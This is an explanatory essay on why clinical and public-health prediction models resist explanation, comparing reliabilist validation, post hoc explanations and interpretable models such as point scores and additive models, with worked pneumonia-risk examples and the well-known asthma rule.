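# Black-box and grey-box models in clinical and public-health decisions: why they resist explanation and what explanations can deliver

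## What makes a clinical model hard to explain

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that turns facts about a patient into an estimate, such as the chance that a mole is cancerous or that someone will be back in hospital within a month. Public-health agencies use similar models to decide where to send staff, vaccines or money. Some of these models are simple enough to fit on an index card. Many of the newer ones are black boxes, meaning that the people who rely on them can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. In *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) count three popular types of machine-learning model among the black boxes: deep neural networks, support-vector machines and random forests. They add that even the designers of a deep network cannot trace how it produced a given output.

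In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. Her doctor wants to know her chance of dying within thirty days, because it affects whether she goes home, to a ward or to intensive care. The hospital has three models that estimate this risk, and some are harder to explain than others.

One is a point score that gives a point for each of five findings: age of 65 or over, new confusion, fast breathing, low blood pressure and a high level of urea in the blood. She has three of them, and a printed table puts patients with three points at 15%. The doctor can check the findings at the bedside, recount the points, and notice that her urea has been high for years because of kidney disease, so it is weak evidence about the infection. Five yes-or-no findings allow only 32 combinations, so the whole model fits on a page. *How transparency changed over time*, a post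 on the AI Alignment Forum, calls models this simple "simulatable", meaning that a person can rerun them mentally and predict the output for a new case.

The hospital's boosted ensemble takes fifty entries from a patient's electronic record, runs them through 500 small decision trees and returns an estimate of 11%. The doctor can check the entries and might find a mistyped potassium level. Anyone with access to the model file can print and read a single tree. But the 11% combines the results of all 500 trees, which are too many for anyone to keep in mind at once.

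An image network takes her chest X-ray, does arithmetic on it with 40 million stored numbers and returns 28%. The doctor can check that the X-ray is hers, recent and not blurred, but can't usefully check the arithmetic that turns it into 28%.

### Why size defeats reading

A feature is one input to a model, such as age or blood pressure. A parameter is a number inside the model. Training is the process of adjusting the parameters until the model's outputs fit past cases. The point score has eleven parameters (a value for each finding and the six risks in the table), or a few more counting the cut-offs for "fast" and "low".

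An ensemble is a model that combines the outputs of many smaller models. In the boosted ensemble the smaller models are decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a number. The training software adds them one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones left. For a patient with features x, the trees give a total

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₅₀₀(x),

and the estimated risk is 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x))), a formula that squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1. A tree of depth 6 has up to six questions in a row, so it can have 2⁶ = 64 ends, and 500 such trees can have 32,000. Each end amounts to a rule: if these six things hold, add this much. A reader who gave every rule ten seconds would need about 89 hours, and would still not have an explanation of the 11%. The woman lands on one end in each tree. Her estimate is the sum of 500 mostly small numbers, each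 of which depends on up to six conditions, and no single one of them is the reason.

Interactions make a model even harder to explain. Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, high urea may indicate a severe infection in a patient with healthy kidneys but mean very little in a patient on dialysis. A reader therefore can't just take the features one at a time and add up their effects, but has to consider combinations too. Fifty features make 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and almost 16 million sets of six, and trees of depth 6 can combine six features at once. A trained ensemble uses only a fraction of these combinations, but a reader cannot know in advance which ones.

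A deep network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, which make up nearly all of the network's parameters, then adds the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to tell what the numbers represent. An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels supplies 262,144 features, none of which means anything alone. Deeper in the network, a medical concept such as fluid at the base of the lung is usually represented by a pattern of activity across many units, each of which takes part in many patterns. The order of units within a layer is also arbitrary. Ten units can be arranged in 3,628,800 different orders without changing any output, as long as their connections move with them.

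A model's size probably does more than its type to make it hard to explain, so traditional statistical models can be opaque too. A weighted sum of five features is easy to read, but the same mathematics is hard to follow with 10,000 overlapping features. According to Hatherley and colleagues, a model becomes opaque when it has more parameters than a person can hold in short-term memory.

### Where the opacity comes from

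Complexity is one of several reasons a model can be a black box. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) separates three forms of opacity in algorithms that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scores. Companies and states may keep an algorithm secret, or the people it affects may lack the technical knowledge to read it. The third form comes from the nature of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they work.

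All of these occur in hospitals. A vendor may treat the formula behind a sepsis alarm as a trade secret, and even the five-item point score would be a black box if its developers never published the points. People also differ in technical knowledge, and Hall and Ordish (2020) observe in *Black box medicine and transparency* that one person may be able to interpret a model that another cannot, even when both have the same information about it. Publishing a model ends the secrecy, and a course or a skilled colleague can make up for missing technical knowledge. Neither helps much with complexity. A hospital that received the image network's full code and all 40 million parameters would understand no better why the woman's risk came out at 28%. Hall and Ordish note that people use "black box" both for models that nobody can interpret and for models that somebody has chosen not to disclose, so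 a complaint about black-box medicine may be about mathematics or about commercial practice.

A model can also be easy to read and still puzzle doctors. In *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, a review of 56 papers, Goisauf and Cano Abadía (2022) take from Ferretti and colleagues the idea of explanatory opacity, where a system finds a pattern that current medical knowledge cannot explain. Suppose the point score had a sixth item, a point for left-handedness, because left-handed patients in the training data died more often. Everyone could see the point and add it up, but nobody could say what left-handedness had to do with pneumonia. A simpler formula would not help, because the missing knowledge is medical.

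Anders Søgaard, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, divides opacity differently, by the stage at which it arises. He calls it training opacity when experts cannot say how the data produced the model's parameters, and inference opacity when they cannot say why the model gives a particular output for a particular input. Training opacity is common because learning algorithms are sensitive to small changes in the data, including changes in the order of the cases. Retraining the image network on the same X-rays in a new order would produce different values for its 40 million parameters, though the network may perform about as well as before.

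The boosted ensemble falls in between. The first question in its first tree was chosen because it best separated patients who died from those who survived in the training data, and a statistician could confirm that by hand. The 400th tree fits the errors left by the previous 399, so its questions have no such simple explanation. The point score is opaque in neither way, provided its developers published the study behind it.

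### One output or the whole model

Explaining a model can mean several things. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Riccardo Guidotti and coauthors distinguish explaining the logic of a whole model from explaining why it produced a particular output. Two other tasks they list are showing a specific property of a model, such as which features influence its outputs, and building a transparent model that performs as well as an opaque one. Hall and Ordish call the first two kinds of explanation global and local interpretability. Global interpretability requires a person to follow the model's reasoning to every possible outcome, which they describe as a very demanding standard.

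A model can be hard to explain globally but easy to explain locally. A decision tree with a million leaves is too large to read as a whole, but one patient's path through it may be only twenty questions long. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy a model has reason to want a global explanation, since the committee is responsible for all future patients, while the doctor of the woman with pneumonia mainly needs a local one. Fenech and Buston (2020), in *AI in Cardiac Imaging*, draw a related distinction between a complete account of how a model works and an account of only the aspects that matter to the person concerned. They think regulators should ask for deeper explanations where the risk is higher and the patients are more vulnerable, but should not demand full explainability of everything.

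### What people want an explanation for

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats opacity as a problem insofar as it threatens two purposes: ensuring that a model works beyond the data it was built from, and getting good decisions from clinician and machine together. Hatherley and colleagues use Maya Krishnan's list of three purposes.

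An explanation could justify accepting a network's output. Suppose the hospital has one intensive-care bed left, and the network's output of 28% would give it to the woman. One argument is that a doctor who cannot understand how the network arrived at 28% is not justified in acting on it.

It could also expose bias or spurious reasoning. Perhaps staff at the hospital that supplied the training data X-rayed their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and the 28% reflects the look of a portable X-ray more than the state of the woman's lungs. A doctor who sees only the figure has no way to notice this.

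An explanation could also help settle disagreements. Suppose a point score estimates a woman's risk at 15%, a neural network estimates it at 28%, and her doctor, who has examined her, would have guessed 10%. Two doctors who differed that much would compare their reasons, but the network gives no reasons for its estimate.

Explanations are more necessary for some purposes than for others. Hatherley and colleagues note that information about a model's reliability can help clinicians justify accepting or overriding its output without an explanation. Separate tests on men and women, or on portable and fixed X-ray machines, can also catch some kinds of bias without one, if someone thinks to run them. A disagreement between a clinician and a model over one patient seems harder to settle without an explanation, because an average over thousands of patients does not show whether the clinician or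 the model is wrong about this one.

Fenech and Buston point out that the human brain is also a black box, given how easily people rationalise their decisions afterwards, and that doctors have practised medicine despite this for millennia. They think part of the difference between doctors and models is that a patient or colleague can question a doctor about the aspects of a decision that matter to them. Hall and Ordish conclude from the same comparison that people should have similar tools for examining machine-learning systems, especially where safety depends on them.

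### Testing a model without opening it

Evaluators can measure how well a model performs without understanding how it works, because they need only its inputs, its outputs and a record of the patients' outcomes.

The most common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. In the pneumonia example, one would pair every patient who died with every patient who survived and calculate the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher estimate, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

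The AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates. If all of them were halved, the woman's 28% would become 14% and the doctor might send her home, but the AUROC would stay the same. Detecting such an error requires checking calibration, which is how closely the estimates match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 of the patients with an estimate of about 20% die. If the original estimates were well calibrated, the halved ones would all be too low by a factor of two.

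Both measures can overstate a model's performance if the test patients resemble the training patients too closely. A network that had learned to rely on the appearance of one hospital's portable X-rays could do well on new patients from that hospital and badly on patients elsewhere. External validation checks for this by testing the model on patients from places or times that were not used to build it.

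It is hard to say how many such systems are in use, but many are authorised for the American market. The *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, from the device centre of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives a total of more than 1,300 authorised AI-enabled devices. More recent counts are higher. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) put the FDA's figure at about 1,450 in June, and *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) found 1,614 devices on the agency's list in September, 1,230 of them in radiology.

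These totals are rough. The FDA says that its list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not comprehensive and that the agency identifies devices mainly by AI-related terms in their public summaries or by their classification, a method that does not separate black boxes from simpler models. The list also leaves out software that American law does not class as a device, including some tools that give clinicians recommendations.

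Authorisation is also weaker evidence than it may sound. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 devices came through a route that requires the maker to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device the FDA had cleared by early December 2025. The search linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and found three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. It may have missed studies that do not name the device, and a device can have sound accuracy figures without an outcome trial. Even so, a doctor who cannot see how a model reaches its output will often have little published evidence of how it affects patients.

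There are four competing views on what to do with models that nobody can read. The first, which Grote calls reliabilism, is that good results in proper tests are enough. The second is that high-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models, whose whole calculation a trained person can read and check. The third keeps the black box and adds a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after training. The fourth favours the grey box, a term used in several senses for a model or system that is transparent in some parts and opaque in others.

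## The view that tested performance is enough

Reliabilists point out that doctors routinely prescribe drugs whose action nobody can fully explain, and they see relying on an image network that a doctor cannot follow as similar. According to Grote, the philosopher Alex John London was the first to make this argument for medical machine learning, in 2019.

### The argument from medicine's own record

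London starts from the expectation, which he traces to ancient Greece, that experts should be able to explain their advice. Structural engineers can justify each design choice in a bridge, but only because they understand nearly all the causes at work in it, such as the loads it must bear and how its materials behave under stress. Doctors have no such understanding of the body. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though the reason it works is still uncertain.

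Theories of mechanism have often misled medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. Researchers had to stop a trial of high-dose beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A in people at high risk of lung cancer because those taking the supplements developed the disease more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, though most had a plausible theory behind them. On this record, a good explanation is weak evidence that a treatment works, much weaker than a good trial.

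Clinical judgement is also partly opaque. A doctor who changes a treatment because a patient is frail and has poor kidney function is often going beyond what trials have covered, and relies on a sense of how such patients tend to fare. Colleagues cannot inspect that sense, and an equally qualified doctor might decide differently. London thinks models have an advantage because evaluators can measure their accuracy and developers can improve it step by step.

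He concludes that models should face the same tests as other medical interventions, and that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to read puts patients at risk. If a hospital replaced a network that finds 90 of every 100 cancers with a readable score that finds 85, it would miss five more cancers in every 100. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes London's charge that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without assurance of some offsetting benefit.

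London also doubts that doctors would learn much from inspecting how a model works. One model of hospital readmissions linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record to a higher risk of readmission. A doctor who knows this still does not know what the negative test indicates, and ordering fewer tests would presumably not prevent readmissions. Anyone who mistakes the association for a cause may use the model for a purpose for which it has not been tested.

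He requires tests on data from varied settings, prospective trials that compare the model with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, use only for the tasks tested, and further checks after deployment. Lunde found outcome studies for only three cleared devices, so the argument probably supports using few of the black boxes now on sale.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what could justify a doctor in believing an opaque model's output. One answer is a second program that describes how the model works. Suppose this program reports that a skin-cancer classifier relied on the size, shape and colour of a mole. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the report, but the second program is opaque too. Explaining it with a third program would repeat the problem.

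Their alternative, computational reliabilism, comes from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek on computer simulations. It holds that people are justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If T stands for "the next set of results is trustworthy", the definition amounts to

P(T | the process is reliable) > P(T | the process is unreliable and its first results were right by luck).

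A tossed coin has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five yes-or-no diagnoses right in a row, but after doing so it is no more likely to get the sixth right. A doctor therefore needs evidence that a good record came from a sound process. Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds of evidence, which they call reliability indicators:

- verification and validation, which compare results with known solutions and with experimental data
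- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on core features of the problem or is an artefact of how someone built the model
- a history of successful and failed implementations
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgement of specialists who assess the system and its results

Durán and Jongsma imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Suppose it reproduces doses already known to be correct, gives nearly the same answers after trivial changes to a patient's record, has been used successfully at other hospitals, and produces doses that oncologists find sensible. On their account, an oncologist could justifiably believe its next answer without knowing how the program reached it. But the justification may not carry over to another hospital. They note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York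 and Copenhagen.

Durán and Jongsma also separate believing an output from acting on it. If a reliable model detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once to be safe, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can accept the estimate and still disagree about how to weigh the risk of sepsis against the side effects. Durán and Jongsma therefore want people to stay involved in the decision. In a 2025 review of the arguments for and against requiring explainability, Blackman likewise finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

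Grote thinks the four indicators cover the right issues but are too vague to apply, because nobody has said how accurate or robust a medical model must be. He also objects that the formal definition is too easy to meet, since a model only slightly better than a poor predecessor could count as reliable. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma had already said that their list was open to additions, such as a measure of the model's uncertainty, and that different indicators justify different degrees of trust. That makes the account more flexible, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a model would still have no threshold to apply.

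### Validation in place of explanation

Other writers reach a similar position because they distrust the explanations. The physicians and computer scientists Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods cannot justify relying on a model's output for a single patient. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out their main objection, the interpretability gap. A heat map colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. If it highlights the base of the woman's left lung, her doctor knows which area mattered but not what in that area affected the output. It might have been fluid, or the blur of a portable X-ray. Doctors tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves, so the map may make them more confident in an output that rests on something else.

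Ghassemi and coauthors accept that explanations can help developers improve a model. For decisions about patients, they would rely on thorough validation in many different populations, with evidence that care improves and that marginalised groups are not disadvantaged. They think this would better provide much of what people want from explanations, such as safety and protection against bias.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) objects to the way developers usually produce explanations. Developers fit a second, simpler model to the black box's predictions, often only for cases close to the one in question, and present it as the explanation. The black box still makes the prediction, and the simpler model cannot match it perfectly, or the two would not differ. A doctor who reads the explanation may falsely believe they know how the black box works,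 which the paper calls "ersatz understanding".

Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels can produce a very different explanation for almost the same image. If regulators insisted on good explanations, developers might also have to avoid the complex models that are hardest to approximate, including some of the most accurate ones for images and genetic data. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Many doctors know little about the trials behind the drugs they prescribe, and reasonably rely on the regulator and other experts.

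They make an exception for scarce resources. If a model helps decide which patients get dialysis when machines are limited, they think fairness may require an interpretable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it is somewhat less accurate. By that reasoning, a hospital could use the image network to help diagnose the woman with pneumonia but should hesitate to use it to allocate the last intensive-care bed.

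### Average results and single patients

A trial shows how well something works across a group. Suppose the hospital tests the image network on 1,000 patients and it correctly predicts whether the patient will survive in 950 cases. If 100 of the patients had portable X-rays and 40 of the 50 errors were among them, the network was right for 60% of those patients and almost 99% of the others. A doctor who relied on the overall figure of 95% would overestimate the network's accuracy for a patient with a portable X-ray.

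Reliabilists can reply that every drug raises the same problem. Doctors prescribe a medicine that helps most patients even though it may do nothing for the next one. Evaluators can also report the network's results for smaller groups, but each division leaves fewer patients to test, and even a small group's results can't show whether the network is right about an individual patient.

Grote thinks the comparison with drugs fails for another reason. If a drug trial includes all the relevant kinds of patient, its results often hold in ordinary practice. But a model's results may not hold even at another hospital in the same city, because a change in cameras, record-keeping or patients can make it perform worse. Poor lighting in a Thai hospital, for example, had this effect on an eye-screening model.

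A model's tested performance may also not last. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Even a fixed model can go out of date. They imagine one that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign that a doubtful scan shows serious cancer. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may keep sending people from that area for unnecessary surgery. The mistake is hard to spot because a patient who stays well after having a harmless tumour removed looks like a success. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials, not the indicators of computational reliabilism, would reveal this overtreatment.

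This counts more against Durán and Jongsma than against London, who asks for trials and repeated checks as conditions change. But it means his approach takes a lot of work, since a hospital may need new evidence whenever its equipment, its patients or the model changes.

### When the doctor and the model disagree

In *Critical Engagement* (2025), Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu describe a doctor who has chosen one treatment when a black box with a better record than human doctors recommends another. Keeping to the original plan means a worse result for the patient on average, but deferring means giving up a considered judgement without learning what was wrong with it, which Lim and colleagues regard as a loss of integrity. They cite Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel, who say that such a disagreement is decided in favour of one side without ever being resolved.

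A reliabilist could offer the doctor evidence about past disagreements. London already asks for studies that compare people and machines on the same task. Suppose that in one such study, doctors and the model disagreed about 100 patients, and the model was right about 70 of them. That would be a good reason to defer to the model by default. It would not help the doctor recognise cases like the other 30, which may include patients whose doctors knew something that was missing from the model's data.

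Durán and Jongsma say in their reply to critics that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are sound. Physicians can check the data for any model, and this will catch some mistakes. Judging the output is harder when a physician disagrees with it, because without an explanation the physician can only compare it with their own opinion, which is already in dispute. In a related objection, Grote says London's account leaves clinicians with little to do except defer to the model.

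Holm accepts that validation may be enough for some decisions, but thinks doctors need explanations when they have to weigh treatment options with patients, an argument related to consent.

### From accuracy to benefit

An accurate output doesn't help a patient if the doctor ignores or misreads it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing the algorithm perform well, and do so more often when they find it opaque. Clinicians also struggle with probabilities and see patterns in noise. So a less accurate model that doctors understand might lead to better care than a more accurate one that they don't.

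Doctors can make more correct decisions with a less accurate model if they follow its advice more often. Suppose doctors are right 75% of the time without help. An opaque model is right 90% of the time, but they follow it in only half of their cases. An interpretable model is right 85% of the time, and they follow it in 90% of cases. If they are equally likely to follow correct and incorrect advice, they will be right in 82.5% of cases with the opaque model (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 75%) and in 84% with the interpretable one (0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 75%). Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard therefore respond to London's charge of lethal prejudice by saying that a blanket preference for accurate black boxes may be one too.

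Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard are right that accuracy figures alone are not enough, but London does not rest his case on those figures. Harm from ignored or misread advice would show up in a trial that measures patients' health, and in the tests with intended users that Babic and colleagues want. If an interpretable model with lower accuracy led to better outcomes in such a trial, a reliabilist would have to prefer it. The objection is strongest against developers and hospitals that test only for accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues do not reject black boxes outright, and expect that some could bring substantial benefits.

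### What clinicians could learn from a model

Lim and colleagues also argue that transparency could make clinicians better at their work through what they call critical engagement. A practitioner examines why a model made a recommendation, judges whether those reasons are good, and then keeps or changes their original judgement. In one example, a doctor sees that a model recommended a different treatment partly because of the patient's ethnicity. The doctor investigates, finds a genetic disposition to a disease that the first assessment had overlooked, and changes the plan. If the model had made a mistake about ethnicity, the doctor could have noticed that too.

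Lim and colleagues concede that this patient would have done just as well if the doctor had deferred to an opaque model. The extra benefit goes to later patients, because the doctor now knows about the disposition. Researchers can learn in the same way. In a study of cardiac-arrest patients treated with a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs, a model linked outcomes to creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. That finding led to a new score for deciding whom to treat this way.

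The reasons a model reveals may also be useless. Lim and colleagues discuss a critic's example of a model that recommends palliative care to a man partly because he plays badminton. They reply that developers should design models to show how relevant reasons bear on a recommendation, and should train doctors to use them. They restrict their claim to interpretable models and black boxes with highly accurate explanations, and take no position on whether the best models can have such explanations.

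As London's warning about associations implies, a link between creatinine and survival does not show that lowering creatinine would save anyone. Lim and colleagues agree that researchers would need to investigate why the link exists. They present critical engagement as one reason to prefer transparent models, a reason that a hospital should weigh against any loss of accuracy.

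## The view that only interpretable models should be used

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that choosing a transparent model usually doesn't reduce accuracy. Rudin wants hospitals, courts and other bodies that make high-stakes decisions to use models people can read instead of relying on separate explanations of models they can't. Grote also favours interpretability by design, which he finds a more promising answer to opacity in medicine than reliabilism or post hoc explanation.

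### Why an explanation must be wrong somewhere

Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin is mainly concerned with explanations that consist of a simpler model fitted to a black box's outputs. If the simpler model matched the black box for every possible patient, the hospital could discard the black box and use the simpler model, which would give the same estimates and be readable. So if there is any reason to keep the black box, the simpler model must differ from it for some patients, and for those patients the explanation is wrong. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is wrong for one in ten, and a doctor cannot tell from the explanation whether a given patient is one of them.

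Even if the two models agreed on every output, they might work differently. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so COMPAS may use only those two factors and still produce scores that a model containing race can imitate. Similarly, a simple model might attribute the pneumonia patient's 11% to her living in a nursing home when the boosted ensemble used only her age.

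The argument is strongest against explanations meant to reproduce a model. But an explanation can be partial without being false. For example, "the ensemble never uses the patient's postcode" can be true even though no one could use that statement to replace the ensemble. Rudin replies that partial explanations often leave out too much to be useful. This objection is weaker, and whether it holds depends on the explanation.

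She also has practical reasons. Doctors often know things that are missing from the database, and with a readable model they can see how much to adjust for them. The woman's doctor can discount the point for urea because her kidneys explain it, but can't tell how much of the ensemble's 11% to discount. Longer lists of inputs also lead to more mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 items. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% for a five-item score.

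### The asthma rule

The best-known medical case for interpretable models began in the mid-1990s with a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks were the most accurate models the project trained. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability.

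Another of the project's methods produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model trained on these records would link asthma to lower risk. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would then send home the kind of patients who had survived in the past because they got intensive care.

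The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to repair it, such as retraining the networks without the asthmatic patients, but they worried that there might be similar patterns they did not know about. If hospitals also treated pregnant women more aggressively, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They decided to go ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but they could correct it by changing a single weight.

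This is awkward for reliabilists. London asks for prospective trials, and a trial was one of the project's goals, but the researchers held the networks back because they feared a trial would endanger patients. Tests on past records would not have revealed the danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, and a model would have scored better for giving them low risks.

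### How additive models work

Caruana and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data two decades later with a generalised additive model. Its form is

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability p of death. The function g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added. For probabilities, that scale is usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The number b is a baseline, and each f is a curve showing how much one feature adds or subtracts at each of its values. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, but an additive model can also fit a U-shape, such as a risk that rises when heart rate is very low or very high.

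A reader can study each curve alone because a feature's contribution does not depend on the other features. But this means the model misses real interactions between features, so Caruana and colleagues add terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) for selected pairs, which people can read as heat maps. The software fits the single curves first, ranks all pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors, and keeps as many of the top pairs as improve predictions on held-back data. The 46 features in the pneumonia data make 1,035 pairs, and the final model used ten.

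Explainable boosting machines are a common version of this design. They add up the outputs of small decision trees, as the boosted ensemble does, but each tree uses only one feature or one pair of features. The outputs of all the trees that use only age, however many there are, add up to a single curve for age.

Suppose the hospital has a small model of this kind, with four features and one pair. It gives the following contributions for the woman with pneumonia.

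| Term | Her value | Contribution to log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.20 |
| Age | 71 | +0.05 |
| Breathing rate | 32 a minute | +0.35 |
| Urea | high | +0.40 |
| Kidney disease | yes | +0.15 |
| Urea with kidney disease | high, yes | −0.50 |
| Total | | −1.75 |

The baseline alone gives a risk of 10%. Her total gives 1 / (1 + e^1.75), or about 15%. Without the pair term, the total would be −1.25 and the risk 22%. This shows the doctor that the model already accounts for her kidneys, so the doctor should not make the same adjustment again.

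A point score is simpler still, because every contribution is a small whole number. Doctors have written hundreds of them by hand. Rudin describes an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that learns them from data by choosing a whole number from −10 to 10 for each feature so as to minimise

average logistic loss + λ × (number of features with non-zero points).

The logistic loss measures how badly the estimated risks fit the outcomes, and λ is the penalty for each extra feature, so a higher λ gives a shorter score. The search is hard because ten candidate features allow 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, sets of points. Rounding the weights of a logistic regression is quicker but tends to lose accuracy. RiskSLIM can find the best or nearly the best score within minutes for a moderate number of features. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before using RiskSLIM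 on a screening questionnaire for adult attention-deficit disorder.

### Finding and repairing the rule

The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also predicted 30-day readmission at a large hospital, training on 195,901 patients and testing on 100,823. The AUROCs were as follows.

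| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs had 56 terms for pneumonia, and its term for asthma lowered the estimated risk. An expert can delete such a term or redraw it so that asthma raises the estimated risk. Because each term averages zero over the training patients, deleting one does not change the general level of the estimates.

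In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because such patients got earlier or more aggressive care. The original project had not noticed these patterns. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had apparently treated such rates as normal, and the records coded them as zero.

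The repair is only partial. Deleting the asthma term does not show how dangerous pneumonia is for asthmatic patients who stay at home, because the records contain few of them. If doctors redraw the term, the new value comes from their judgement. A model retrained without asthma could also relearn part of the pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease, which were both among the 46 features.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

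In these two tasks, using a readable model sacrificed almost no accuracy. The additive model with pairs had the highest AUROC for pneumonia and was 0.0002 behind boosted trees for readmission. The comparison did not include the neural networks of the 1990s, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes the additive model as equal in accuracy to the best of them. Chance may explain some of the small gaps for pneumonia, since probably fewer than 500 of the test patients died. The team was also testing its own method, and Rudin complains that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with. She has complex models in mind, but the same could happen with additive ones.

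She has a theory about why results like these should be common. For any dataset, take the best model anyone can find and collect every other model that is nearly as good:

R(ε) = {f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}.

This is the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Because data are finite, many models may fit them about equally well while making different predictions for individual patients. If the set is large and varied, a simple model could probably closely approximate some of its members, so the set probably contains simple models too. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because random forests, neural networks and other methods with very different structures often perform about equally well on the same data.

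The argument gives a reason to look for a readable model but does not guarantee that one exists for a given task or that anyone can find it. It also depends on ε, the loss of accuracy that counts as small. If many readable models are about equally good, two hospitals could choose different ones and give the same woman different reasons for her risk. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them.

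She also thinks that comparisons on a fixed dataset miss part of the benefit of interpretable models. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but the team could correct errors in the data because they could interpret the results, and this improved the predictions significantly. Hospital records have similar problems, as the missing heart rates show.

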